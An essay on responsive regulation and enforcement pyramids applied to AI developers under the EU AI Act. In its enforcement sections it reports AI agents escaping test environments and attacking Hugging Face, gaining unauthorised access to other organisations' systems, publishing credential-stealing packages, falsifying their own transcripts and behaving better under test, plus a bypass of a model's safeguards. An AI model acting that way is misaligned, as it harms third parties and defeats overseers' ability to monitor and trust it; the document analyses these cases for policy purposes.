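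Companies respond to the power they think a regulator has, which may differ from its actual power. The sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors in the 1980s, when the fines they worked with were tiny. The inspectors therefore played up the humiliation of a court appearance and presented enforcement as a process that would not stop until the company complied. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last in a litigious country like the United States, where one determined company could expose it in court.

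A credible next enforcement step also discourages companies from delaying. Even when complying costs less than the eventual penalty, a company may gain by negotiating first, because it postpones the expense and may win concessions. If each month of delay brings a higher penalty or more frequent inspections, the company no longer gains by stalling.

When a company reforms, the regulator should return to milder enforcement. A company that fixes the problem and still gets the same treatment has no reason to fix the next one, and Ayres and Braithwaite warn that punishing people who now comply damages the authority's legitimacy. The regulator should still keep the earlier violation in mind. Suppose the developer in the earlier invented case hands over the missing test records after a fine. The regulator would drop any further penalty and go back to ordinary requests, but it would note how long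 the records took to arrive and allow less time if the same thing happened again. This is still tit-for-tat, but the regulator has more than two moves to choose from.

### How punishment produces defiance

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a taxpayer called Smith who thinks of himself as honest but misreads a rule and claims too large a deduction. If the auditor treats this as a mistake, Smith apologises and pays. If the auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens to punish him, Smith resists. His deduction and the possible penalty are the same in both cases, so what he stands to gain or lose can't explain the difference. He resists out of defiance, in reaction to unfair treatment.

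Companies can develop the same grievance when rules make no sense where they are applied. The political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan called this regulatory unreasonableness in their 1982 book *Going by the Book*. An inspector insists on a uniform requirement at a site where it brings no benefit, and won't listen when the company explains why. Ayres and Braithwaite take from them the idea that mainly punitive enforcement creates a business subculture of resistance, in which companies teach one another how to obstruct and counterattack. Their example of bad enforcement is the American workplace safety agency OSHA, whose frequent small fines, with no serious sanction behind them, annoyed companies without deterring them.

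The criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed in 1993 that a sanction is likely to provoke more offending when four conditions hold. The offender considers the sanction unfair, because officials were disrespectful or the penalty was arbitrary or excessive. He has weak ties to the authority and the community behind it. He feels that the sanction condemns him as a person rather than what he did. And he refuses to feel ashamed, taking pride in standing apart. Sherman expected the same sanction to deter offenders who have strong ties and accept the shame. His theory is about individuals, but a company might also meet his conditions. A developer with its headquarters and most of its staff abroad has weak ties to the regulator, and a press release that calls it reckless condemns the company as a whole.

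Unwilling companies defy regulators in different ways. Valerie Braithwaite, a social psychologist who studied nursing homes and later taxpayers, distinguishes five motivational postures, or stances that people take towards an authority. The right-hand column below applies them to AI developers for illustration.

| Posture | Attitude to the authority | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The rules are worthwhile and obeying them is right | Reports a failed safety test before anyone asks |
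| Capitulation | The authority is in charge and leaves you alone if you do as it says | Answers every question and volunteers nothing |
| Resistance | The authority is out to catch people, so one has to stand up to it | Contests each request and complains in public |
| Disengagement | The authority isn't worth dealing with | Lets deadlines pass and shrugs at the penalty |
| Game-playing | The law is something to work around | Restructures so that the rule no longer applies |

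People shift between postures toward a regulator. Australian small-business owners, for example, cooperated with the tax authority in some circumstances and defied it in others. Resistance is mostly a complaint about how the authority behaves, so fairer treatment could reduce it. Fairer treatment is less likely to reduce game-playing or disengagement, because someone who regards the law as a puzzle has no grievance for the regulator to settle. A regulator may therefore find it easier to repair relations with a company that quarrels with it publicly than with one whose lawyers are quietly looking for gaps in the rules.

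Fines can also weaken compliance without making anyone angry. If people do something because they think it right, a payment or penalty can give them a different reason and weaken the original one. Economists call this crowding out. In a study of Israeli day-care centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a small fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a review of more than 50 experiments in which rewards, surveillance and deadlines that people found controlling reduced their motivation once the incentive was gone.

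They derive from this a principle of minimal sufficiency, which is to use the least conspicuous pressure that still works. Braithwaite (2018) stresses that this differs from minimal deterrence, since too little pressure is also a mistake. Much of the experimental evidence comes from children and college students, and a good deal of it concerns rewards. An engineer who tests models carefully out of conviction could plausibly become more grudging if every test turned into a compliance exercise. It is much less certain that a whole company would react the same way.

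### Evidence from the field

Much of the early data comes from Australian nursing homes. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small nursing homes and compared their answers with self-reported compliance and official inspection records. Executives who thought that violations would be detected complied somewhat better. It made no difference how certain or severe they thought the sanctions were.

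Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, followed 410 homes in four Australian states that had inspections between 1988 and 1990. Repeated measurement makes it easier to tell whether beliefs about enforcement come before compliance or just accompany it. They again found only partial support for deterrence, this time among executives who thought detection was likely. The regulator had a narrow range of sanctions, so neither result is much evidence about the effect of a fine large enough to show up in a multinational's accounts.

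The inspectors' manner did affect compliance. Some teams showed disapproval of a violation but still treated the manager as a respectable person, which criminologists call reintegrative shaming. Compliance improved significantly in the homes these teams visited and fell in homes visited by more stigmatising teams. Results for tolerant, understanding teams were in between. Reintegrative shaming had a larger benefit where the home and the inspectors depended on each other, and no effect where they did not. This fits Sherman's view that ties to the authority matter.

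Braithwaite's *Trust and Compliance* (1994) also found that homes improved more when managers felt trusted. But inspectors were more distrustful towards homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so some of the link may exist because poor care led to distrust. The nursing home studies appear to share one sample, so we shouldn't count them as independent confirmations.

Taxation provides a clear case of mass defiance. During the 1990s, 42,000 Australians put money into heavily marketed investment schemes with generous tax breaks. In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office told them they had abused the system and owed back taxes, and most of them resisted its attempts to recover the money. Murphy, in *An examination of taxpayers' attitudes towards the Australian tax system*, surveyed 2,301 of the investors and 2,040 taxpayers from the general population. The investors were more disillusioned with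 the tax system, more hostile to the Taxation Office and more likely to resent paying tax. She attributes the resistance partly to how the office handled the matter.

People who have just received a large tax bill have an obvious motive to call it unfair, and those who buy aggressive tax schemes may have disliked the tax office before it wrote to them. In *The role of trust in nurturing compliance*, Murphy used a survey of 2,292 taxpayers accused of avoidance to argue that people who see a regulator as fair come to trust its motives and defer to its decisions voluntarily. But the influence could also run the other way, since people who trust an authority are likelier to call it fair. Data on 659 taxpayers followed over time are more persuasive because they link harsh penalties to later non-compliance.

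For larger companies, the best evidence concerns the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition law. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) notes that hardly anyone had tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole. It separates two versions of the theory. In the tit-for-tat version, the regulator matches its toughness to the company's conduct. In the restorative version, the regulator tries to get the company to talk through the harm and repair it. A regulator could do well on one and badly on the other, so a study that doesn't distinguish them could easily mislead.

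Parker and Nielsen found that businesses which saw the ACCC as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair also had better attitudes to compliance. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite predicted. But only a minority of businesses saw the ACCC that way, even though the theory originated in Australia. The study also relied on businesses' perceptions, and a company may view its regulator favourably simply because it had an easier time with it.

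*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) studied food inspectors through observation, interviews and a survey. The inspectors used different styles in comparable cases and often couldn't apply the style they thought most suitable. Businesses tended to experience them as more coercive than they meant to be, so an inspector may believe he is still at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid while the business thinks he is halfway up. Several of the more favourable studies come from Braithwaite and his collaborators, so this less favourable result from outsiders deserves considerable weight.

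On the whole, the evidence supports the claim that regulators can reduce compliance by treating companies in ways they experience as unfair or contemptuous. There is much weaker evidence that escalating through the enforcement pyramid in order works better than another sequence, because few regulators have escalated in the way the theory describes.

### Objections and replies

Critics say regulators are bad at reading motives, and the theory's own fieldwork illustrates this. One nursing home administrator cried and said she cared about her patients when inspectors presented their criticisms. The inspectors disagreed about whether this was true. Braithwaite later watched her for three days and decided she cared deeply and also enjoyed power. Ayres and Braithwaite would reply that the inspectors didn't need to know her motives, since the pyramid starts at the same place for everybody and responds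 to what the company does. That answers only part of the objection, because conduct can be as ambiguous as motive, as with the developer whose incomplete folder could mean concealment or a clerical mistake.

Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, point out that where a risk is potentially catastrophic, the right response may be to go straight to the higher levels of the pyramid. The theory largely allows this. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, calls starting low a presumption, which can be overridden. The 1992 book also accepts that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking company that the regulator will meet only once, and that the state may have to punish the most serious offences straight away. For the rare company that doesn't respond to incentives, it recommends measures that make the company unable to do harm, such as revoking its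 licence. But the pyramid gives less guidance as the exceptions increase, and the regulator has to judge the danger before it knows much about it.

An enforcement pyramid can also have too few levels. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of rising seriousness and a law with only two penalties, which suit the third and fourth. The two lesser offences go unpunished because either penalty would be an outrage, and the worst is punished too lightly. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air has the same problem. Using that power is politically impossible except in an extreme case, and the station knows it, so a very harsh law can lead to very little enforcement.

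The middle steps in a statute help only if officials use them. In *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, Welsh (2009) examined the civil penalties available to Australia's corporate regulator. They fit into an enforcement pyramid on paper, but the regulator did not use them in the way responsive regulation theory envisages.

Christine Parker's objection is more worrying because it applies even to a regulator that does everything right. In *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006), she studied how Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, enforced the law against cartels, which are secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or share out markets. Fines alone often failed to create a lasting commitment to comply because they didn't address whether businesspeople thought cartels were wrong. The ACCC therefore added a moral message to its penalties. Such a message can work when politicians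 and the public agree that the conduct is serious, but political support for that view was lacking in Australia. Offenders were then likely to see the message as unfair or stigmatising, which made long-term compliance worse, and big companies were likely to lobby for a weaker regulator. Parker calls this the compliance trap. She expects most regulators to avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly and therefore ineffectively.

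*What Do Australian Businesses Really Think of the ACCC* (Parker and Nielsen, 2007) recounts that the ACCC faced political criticism from big business, which peaked in 2002 and 2003, at the end of Allan Fels's time as chairman. Australia later made cartels a crime, and the ACCC argued that the fear of jail would deter them and the stigma of a criminal trial would encourage compliance. According to Competition Policy International's *Education Before Enforcement?*, research at the University of Melbourne found problems with both assumptions. Raising the maximum penalty apparently isn't enough to make people regard an offence as grave.

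One response is to choose the early cases carefully. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that an agency with strong powers but timid politicians can gain a great deal by winning one famous case with political backing. This may work, but the agency has to wait for a scandal and will tolerate a lot in the meantime. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, relies more on legitimacy, arguing that an authority that engages seriously with the democratic will of the people rarely needs the coercion at the top. I think the trap is a problem for this reply, since a regulator can't produce a democratic consensus where none exists.

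### What carries over to AI

None of these studies involved AI developers, so the uncited claims below are inference. Some of the conditions for responsive regulation look favourable. There are only a few leading developers, so a regulator can know each of them well and will deal with them repeatedly. Their staff also disagree among themselves. A safety researcher whose managers have overruled her is in much the same position as the mine safety director who took the inspector aside. If the inspectors arrive with accusations, the company's lawyers will probably sit in on every conversation, and she will keep quiet.

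The speed at which AI changes is another reason to start with persuasion. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments begin with broad principles for the most advanced AI, supervise closely how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules over time. They argue that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. But they acknowledge that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. In a dispute, a developer can more easily feel that the regulator made up the offence afterwards if it has failed to be "safe and secure" in the regulator's opinion than if it knows it has broken a numerical limit. A regulator that relies on principles should therefore explain its reasons before it mentions a penalty.

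Developers' wealth affects the middle of the enforcement pyramid most. A warning letter costs them nothing and a moderate fine very little, while withdrawing a model that millions of people use may be as hard politically as taking a television station off the air. The EU's AI Act has a formal sequence from questions to withdrawal, but it matters more whether a company believes the regulator would use the steps in between. Useful middle steps would hurt a rich company without cutting off its customers. For instance, the regulator could require an outside monitor at the company's expense, or block one risky feature while leaving the rest of the product on sale.

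Because there are so few companies, every serious case is also a public test of the regulator. A tax office that loses one appeal has thousands of other cases, but an AI regulator that loses its first case against a leading developer may have only four or five other companies to supervise, all of which will have read the judgment. The regulator therefore has reason to prepare its first case thoroughly and to avoid bluffing.

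Irreversible harm is the most serious difficulty with trying persuasion first. This policy relies on learning from failure, so it works only if the regulator is still around to take the next step. Suppose persuasion works nine times out of ten, while restricting a product at once always prevents the harm but does 10 units of harm itself, through lost sales and resentment. If a failed attempt at persuasion leads to 50 units of harm, persuading first does 5 units of harm on average and is the better choice. If a failed attempt leads to 10,000 units, persuasion would have to work more than 999 times in 1,000 to be the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the starting step should probably depend on the worst plausible harm as well as on how cooperative the company has been.

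A regulator should therefore respond differently at first to a late report than to a model that might help someone build a weapon, even if the same well-behaved developer is responsible for both. It can start with a severe measure without blaming the developer. For example, it can explain that it is stopping a release because the danger is uncertain, make clear that it isn't accusing anyone, and say what evidence would lift the order. Sherman's conditions and the nursing home results suggest that such an order should provoke less defiance than a penalty that costs the developer the same amount. Nobody has tested this on a company that stands to lose its lead over a competitor, and such a company may fight the order however politely it is worded.

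The compliance trap seems to fit AI well. Many people agree that it would be wrong to release a model that causes a catastrophe, but few feel the same about a missing risk report. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* examines whether the public supports a law's content, whether it accepts the legislator's authority, and whether legal guilt matches moral guilt. For AI rules, the answer to each question can be no. Americans may not accept that the EU should decide what an American company releases, and a developer can be legally responsible for something its AI agent did that no employee intended or foresaw. A regulator that moralises about such a case invites the reaction Parker described. It would probably do better to reserve moral condemnation for concealment, which most people already consider wrong, and to treat an honest failure as a safety problem that the developer has to fix.

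## Requests for information, audits and access to models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a short enforcement pyramid for general-purpose AI models, from requests for information to withdrawal and fines. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By early December, the Commission had used only requests for information.

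Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure the model and report serious incidents.

### The four steps

| Step | Trigger | What the developer must do | Cost of refusing |
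|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission wants to check compliance, or its scientific panel asks for information | Send the material by the deadline | A fine, which also applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | Give access to the model | A fine |
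| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission considers them necessary and appropriate | Comply with the rules, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | A deliberate or negligent breach of the rules, or refusal of an earlier step | Pay, or go to the EU's Court of Justice | The court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for ignoring a request for information and for breaking the safety rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A developer that hides a serious breach therefore doesn't face a higher maximum for hiding it, unless the Commission fines it separately for each offence.

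The Commission doesn't need to suspect anything before it requests information. It can also act on behalf of the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a third of the panel's members must authorise an information request, while an alert about a dangerous model requires a simple majority. Such an alert can lead directly to an evaluation. A developer can therefore answer every question well and still have to give evaluators access to its model, because they are investigating the model's risk.

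Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on less evidence than it needs to order the developer to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission can order mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but no such condition applies to the harsher orders. Any measure must still be necessary and appropriate, which should limit how far the Commission can exploit this difference. A developer can also avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter.

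Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings can lead to a fine, but it gives the Commission no further investigative powers. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can also block a model from the market before opening proceedings, based on a provisional finding that the developer broke the rules.

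Under these rules, a developer gains little by stalling. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is ongoing, that period starts only when the conduct ends, and any investigative step restarts it.

### The first requests

Sources disagree about when the Commission first used these powers. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on 26 August. The most reliable date is 24 August, given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's date may reflect a LinkedIn post from that weekend by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, which Boursorama's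 *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

It is also somewhat unclear whether companies had to answer. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In other parts of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers and misleads the regulator. Mondaq explains that under the AI Act this rule applies to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as those built by the same company as the underlying model. Article 91 gives model providers no such option, and they have to supply the information.

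The August requests were therefore binding, whatever they were called. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports that refusing a request is enough for a fine. Euractiv adds that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company may then be fined if it ignores that one too. Article 101 doesn't require a second request, so the Commission seems to have chosen to give companies another chance. A misleading answer is riskier than a late one because the Commission can punish it without asking again.

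The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months.

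The AI Office no longer depends entirely on what developers choose to tell it. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for downstream companies, which build products on other companies' models. These companies can also file formal complaints, which Mondaq expects to become a significant source of cases. A downstream company may notice that a model's documentation is wrong long before the Office does, though it may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

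### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests.

Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had told them about these incidents before the public knew. The Commission began with talks, and the companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

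In August, the Commission had refused to name any recipients. On 9 October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents the same day, which the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page also records. AWP quotes Virkkunen as saying that companies' warnings about their own dangerous systems might be marketing, but that a company shouldn't release a system it believes is very dangerous. This is reasonable, but a developer whose answers are still due could hear it as a judgment on its character. It could also discourage companies from speaking openly about risks.

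The Commission asked a second round of questions in November. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission has confirmed the replies, but the exact date is less certain because KultureGeek is a small French technology site.

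On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so it had not yet opened proceedings, evaluated either company's model under Article 92 or fined anyone.

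Formal proceedings could also worsen relations with the US government. Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter that calls for the full sequence from evaluations to market removal and fines. The letter came from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. It also argues that the most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should learn to verify them.

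The Commission has moved from talks to formal questions and then to further questions, and it may soon open proceedings. This resembles an enforcement pyramid, but it isn't yet escalation between two sides, because there is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has refused a request or retaliated. The Commission is asking more because it didn't learn enough from the earlier answers. The escalation could become two-sided if the Commission opens proceedings, since each company would then have to consider whether an answer might help to prove an infringement.

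### Scope and the research exemption

The strongest legal objection is that the AI Act may not cover a model used only inside the company that developed it. Under Article 2 (reproduced as amended in July in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. An internal model may never reach a market. This matters in the Hugging Face case because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

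GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July during the incident, also took part. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident under the Act, and that the duty to report then extended to every model that had played a significant role. If only unreleased models had been involved, the duty would have been much less certain. A regulator's access to the facts shouldn't depend on whether one of the models involved happened to have been released.

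Legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion into a software platform hardly fits, because "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

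The Institute favours the broader reading because the reporting duty exists to inform the regulator of dangers it can't see for itself. This argument is persuasive about what the law should achieve, but less persuasive as a reason to fine a company that relied on the wording. The Commission would therefore do better to clarify the definition before it punishes anyone for an omission.

California's law leaves a wider gap. The Institute points out that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm to have occurred already, so an agent's escape and cyberattack often wouldn't have to be reported. The law also doesn't authorise the state's emergency office to demand a follow-up report, so California can receive a short description of an incident and have no specific power to ask the questions that the Commission asked in October.

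Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the research exemption prevents the Commission from investigating testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The agents escaped during tests, so on a plain reading the Commission can ask about the finished product but not about what happened in the tests.

One argument against applying the exemption is that Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. This duty would mean little if all development before release were exempt. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory,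 so the agents' accidental escape onto the internet doesn't fit it well.

The Commission therefore seems to have a stronger case that a company's general risk management infringed the Act than that the escape of an unreleased model did. It could argue that a company that sells advanced models in Europe must have adequate safeguards for developing them, and that the escape is evidence that the company lacked them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls it an open question whether the Act applies to models that escape testing, and probably only a court can answer it. A developer that takes the question to court is contesting the Commission's authority, which alone doesn't justify a harsher measure.

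### Trade secrets and model weights

Even a developer that accepts the Commission's authority may not want to hand over what it asks for. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* observes that developers have become increasingly reluctant to disclose their training data as competition has grown, while copyright holders want more transparency. Mondaq notes that the August requests were partly meant to help copyright holders find out whether companies had used their work. An honest answer could help a rival or give a copyright holder grounds to sue. Promises of confidentiality don't reduce these risks for a summary that the law requires the company to publish.

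For material that stays with the regulator, the implementing act forbids the Commission to disclose trade secrets from its proceedings. The Commission can require the company to justify each claim of secrecy document by document and to supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets. A company that disagrees with a planned disclosure has one week to object. Lawyers will be tempted to mark everything as confidential, but an official who has to read the result may see this as obstruction.

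The Institute for Law & AI points out that EU regulators can also share the information a developer gives the Commission with their American counterparts under Article 78(5). This could help both governments respond to an incident, but the developer has to consider how a second authority might use its answers.

The implementing act goes furthest on model access. An evaluation decision can require access to a model through the interface that customers use, and to its source code, hosting infrastructure and weights (the numbers it learned in training). Evaluators may also inspect and change the model's internal state while interacting with it. Their access can match or exceed that of the developer's employees, and the developer may not impose technical or other restrictions that substantially obstruct the evaluation.

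Anyone who copies the weights has essentially stolen the model. The Commission recognises this danger, since it asked developers in its August requests how they prevent such theft. Yet each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound.

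This power is justified because a developer that could see which tests the evaluators run could train the model to pass them. But the logs that would show the tests also help a security team notice an intruder, so a developer could object in good faith to switching them off. Since the Commission specifies the technical means and conditions of access in each decision, it could let evaluators work on the developer's machines, without copying the weights. It could also start with the customer interface and ask for the weights only if the first tests leave an important question open. A developer that refused those terms would find it harder to cite security as the reason.

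### Who chooses the evaluators

The Commission can carry out an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, under its procurement rules, or directly from the scientific panel. The developer can't veto an appointment but can submit reasoned objections, and the Commission may end the appointment if these clearly show that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

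When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contract with the developer or another provider in at least the previous twelve months. This is difficult in practice because the people who can test the most advanced models often learned how by working for the companies that build them. Anthropic's tests relied on an outside partner, Irregular, whose misconfiguration gave the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek.

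A strict standard of independence for outside evaluators excludes some of the most experienced ones, while a lenient standard could let a rival's contractor examine the model. A developer may reasonably object to either. But to outsiders, an objection to a particular expert looks much like an attempt to avoid the evaluation. The developer can show the difference by naming other experts it would accept.

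### Offers of access and the Code of Practice

Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers to offer access to their models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cyber model, while Anthropic had not yet done so for Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. It is unclear from the delay whether Anthropic had good reasons to be cautious with such a model or merely commercial ones.

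Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department responsible for AI. In the same parliamentary reply, Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory where necessary from August. The Commission therefore could not compel access during the delay, and the dispute never led to a refused inspection. The prospect of mandatory access may have encouraged Anthropic's offer, as may the public comparison with OpenAI.

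Some companies have openly resisted the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how a provider can show that it complies with the AI Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, and Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts as harmful to innovation.

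Companies are free not to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but they give up some advantages. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* lists a lighter administrative burden and greater legal certainty for signatories. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and will focus on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it fulfils them. It can expect more questions, and it may see these as punishment for refusing to sign, even if the Commission is asking only because it has less information about the company.

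### Disagreement and evasion

Two older cases show how companies have evaded regulators. Volkswagen installed software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them. The discovery of this software in 2015 led to criminal convictions, billions in penalties and stricter testing in Europe. Uber used a tool to identify officials who were investigating its drivers and show them a false version of its app. This prompted a criminal investigation in the United States and was one of the reasons London refused to renew the company's licence in 2017.

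No AI developer is publicly known to have done anything comparable in response to the Commission. Meta and xAI disagreed openly, Meta by refusing to sign a voluntary code and xAI by signing only part of it. The argument over the research exemption is also a disagreement. Anthropic was under no order to give access, so the Mythos delay is neither evasion nor a breach of any duty.

The companies without a training-data summary may be breaking the law, but openly, because anyone can see that the summary is missing. Those that also ignored the AI Office's informal questions come closest to what Valerie Braithwaite calls disengagement. Some may be acting legally, since the Act gives providers of models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

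The hardest case to classify is an incident that OpenAI did not report. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI attributes OpenAI's silence at least partly to uncertainty about the reporting duty. It adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI's silence about RubyGems was a form of disagreement if the company read the definition narrowly and concluded that it had nothing to report, though the regulator couldn't see that disagreement. It was evasion if staff believed that the incident was reportable and kept quiet, but there is no public evidence that they did. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack, although a literal reading of the law might not have required it.

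The November questions leave less room for this ambiguity. Before them, a company could stay silent about an incident it thought fell outside the definition. Once the Commission asks how many incidents there were, a company that leaves one out has to say so and explain why, or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

A false answer to a request for information doesn't prove that anyone at the company lied. According to the Institute for Law & AI, some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, and a developer could pass such a record to the Commission in good faith. A model can also behave better in a test than in use without its developer having arranged it, whereas Volkswagen programmed its cars to do so. An inspector who finds a discrepancy therefore needs to learn what the developer's staff knew before accusing the company of evasion. A developer that wants the benefit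 of the doubt should keep records that its own agents can't alter.

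## Suspending a product

A product usually stays on sale while a regulator questions its developer. In a suspension, the regulator stops sales before asking its questions. This suits a danger too urgent for an exchange of letters, but it can cause large losses before anyone has established the facts.

### How a suspension differs from a fine

A developer that appeals a fine can often postpone payment until the court rules, whereas a suspended product stops earning on the first day. Customers who did nothing wrong lose the product too. Some complain to the government, so the regulator also comes under pressure to resolve the dispute.

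Suppose a suspension costs a developer 2 a day. The regulator offers to lift it after ten days if the developer accepts conditions that cost 50, so settling costs 70 in total. A lawsuit costs 10 and takes 60 days, during which the suspension continues, so suing costs 130 in total and the developer settles even if it is certain to win. If the regulator had imposed a fine of 130 instead, payable only after the judgment, a developer certain to win would sue, because suing would cost it only 10. It would also fight the suspension if a court could pause the order within ten days, since suing would then cost 30.

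In this invented example, the speed of the courts matters more than the strength of the developer's case. If courts are slow, a regulator can win concessions with an order that no judge would uphold. But a court that pauses orders quickly will sometimes put a dangerous product back on sale. The harm from such a product can grow daily, and a fine imposed a year later doesn't undo it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

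On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved, traces the suspension to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during an unrelated call with White House officials. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios'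 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

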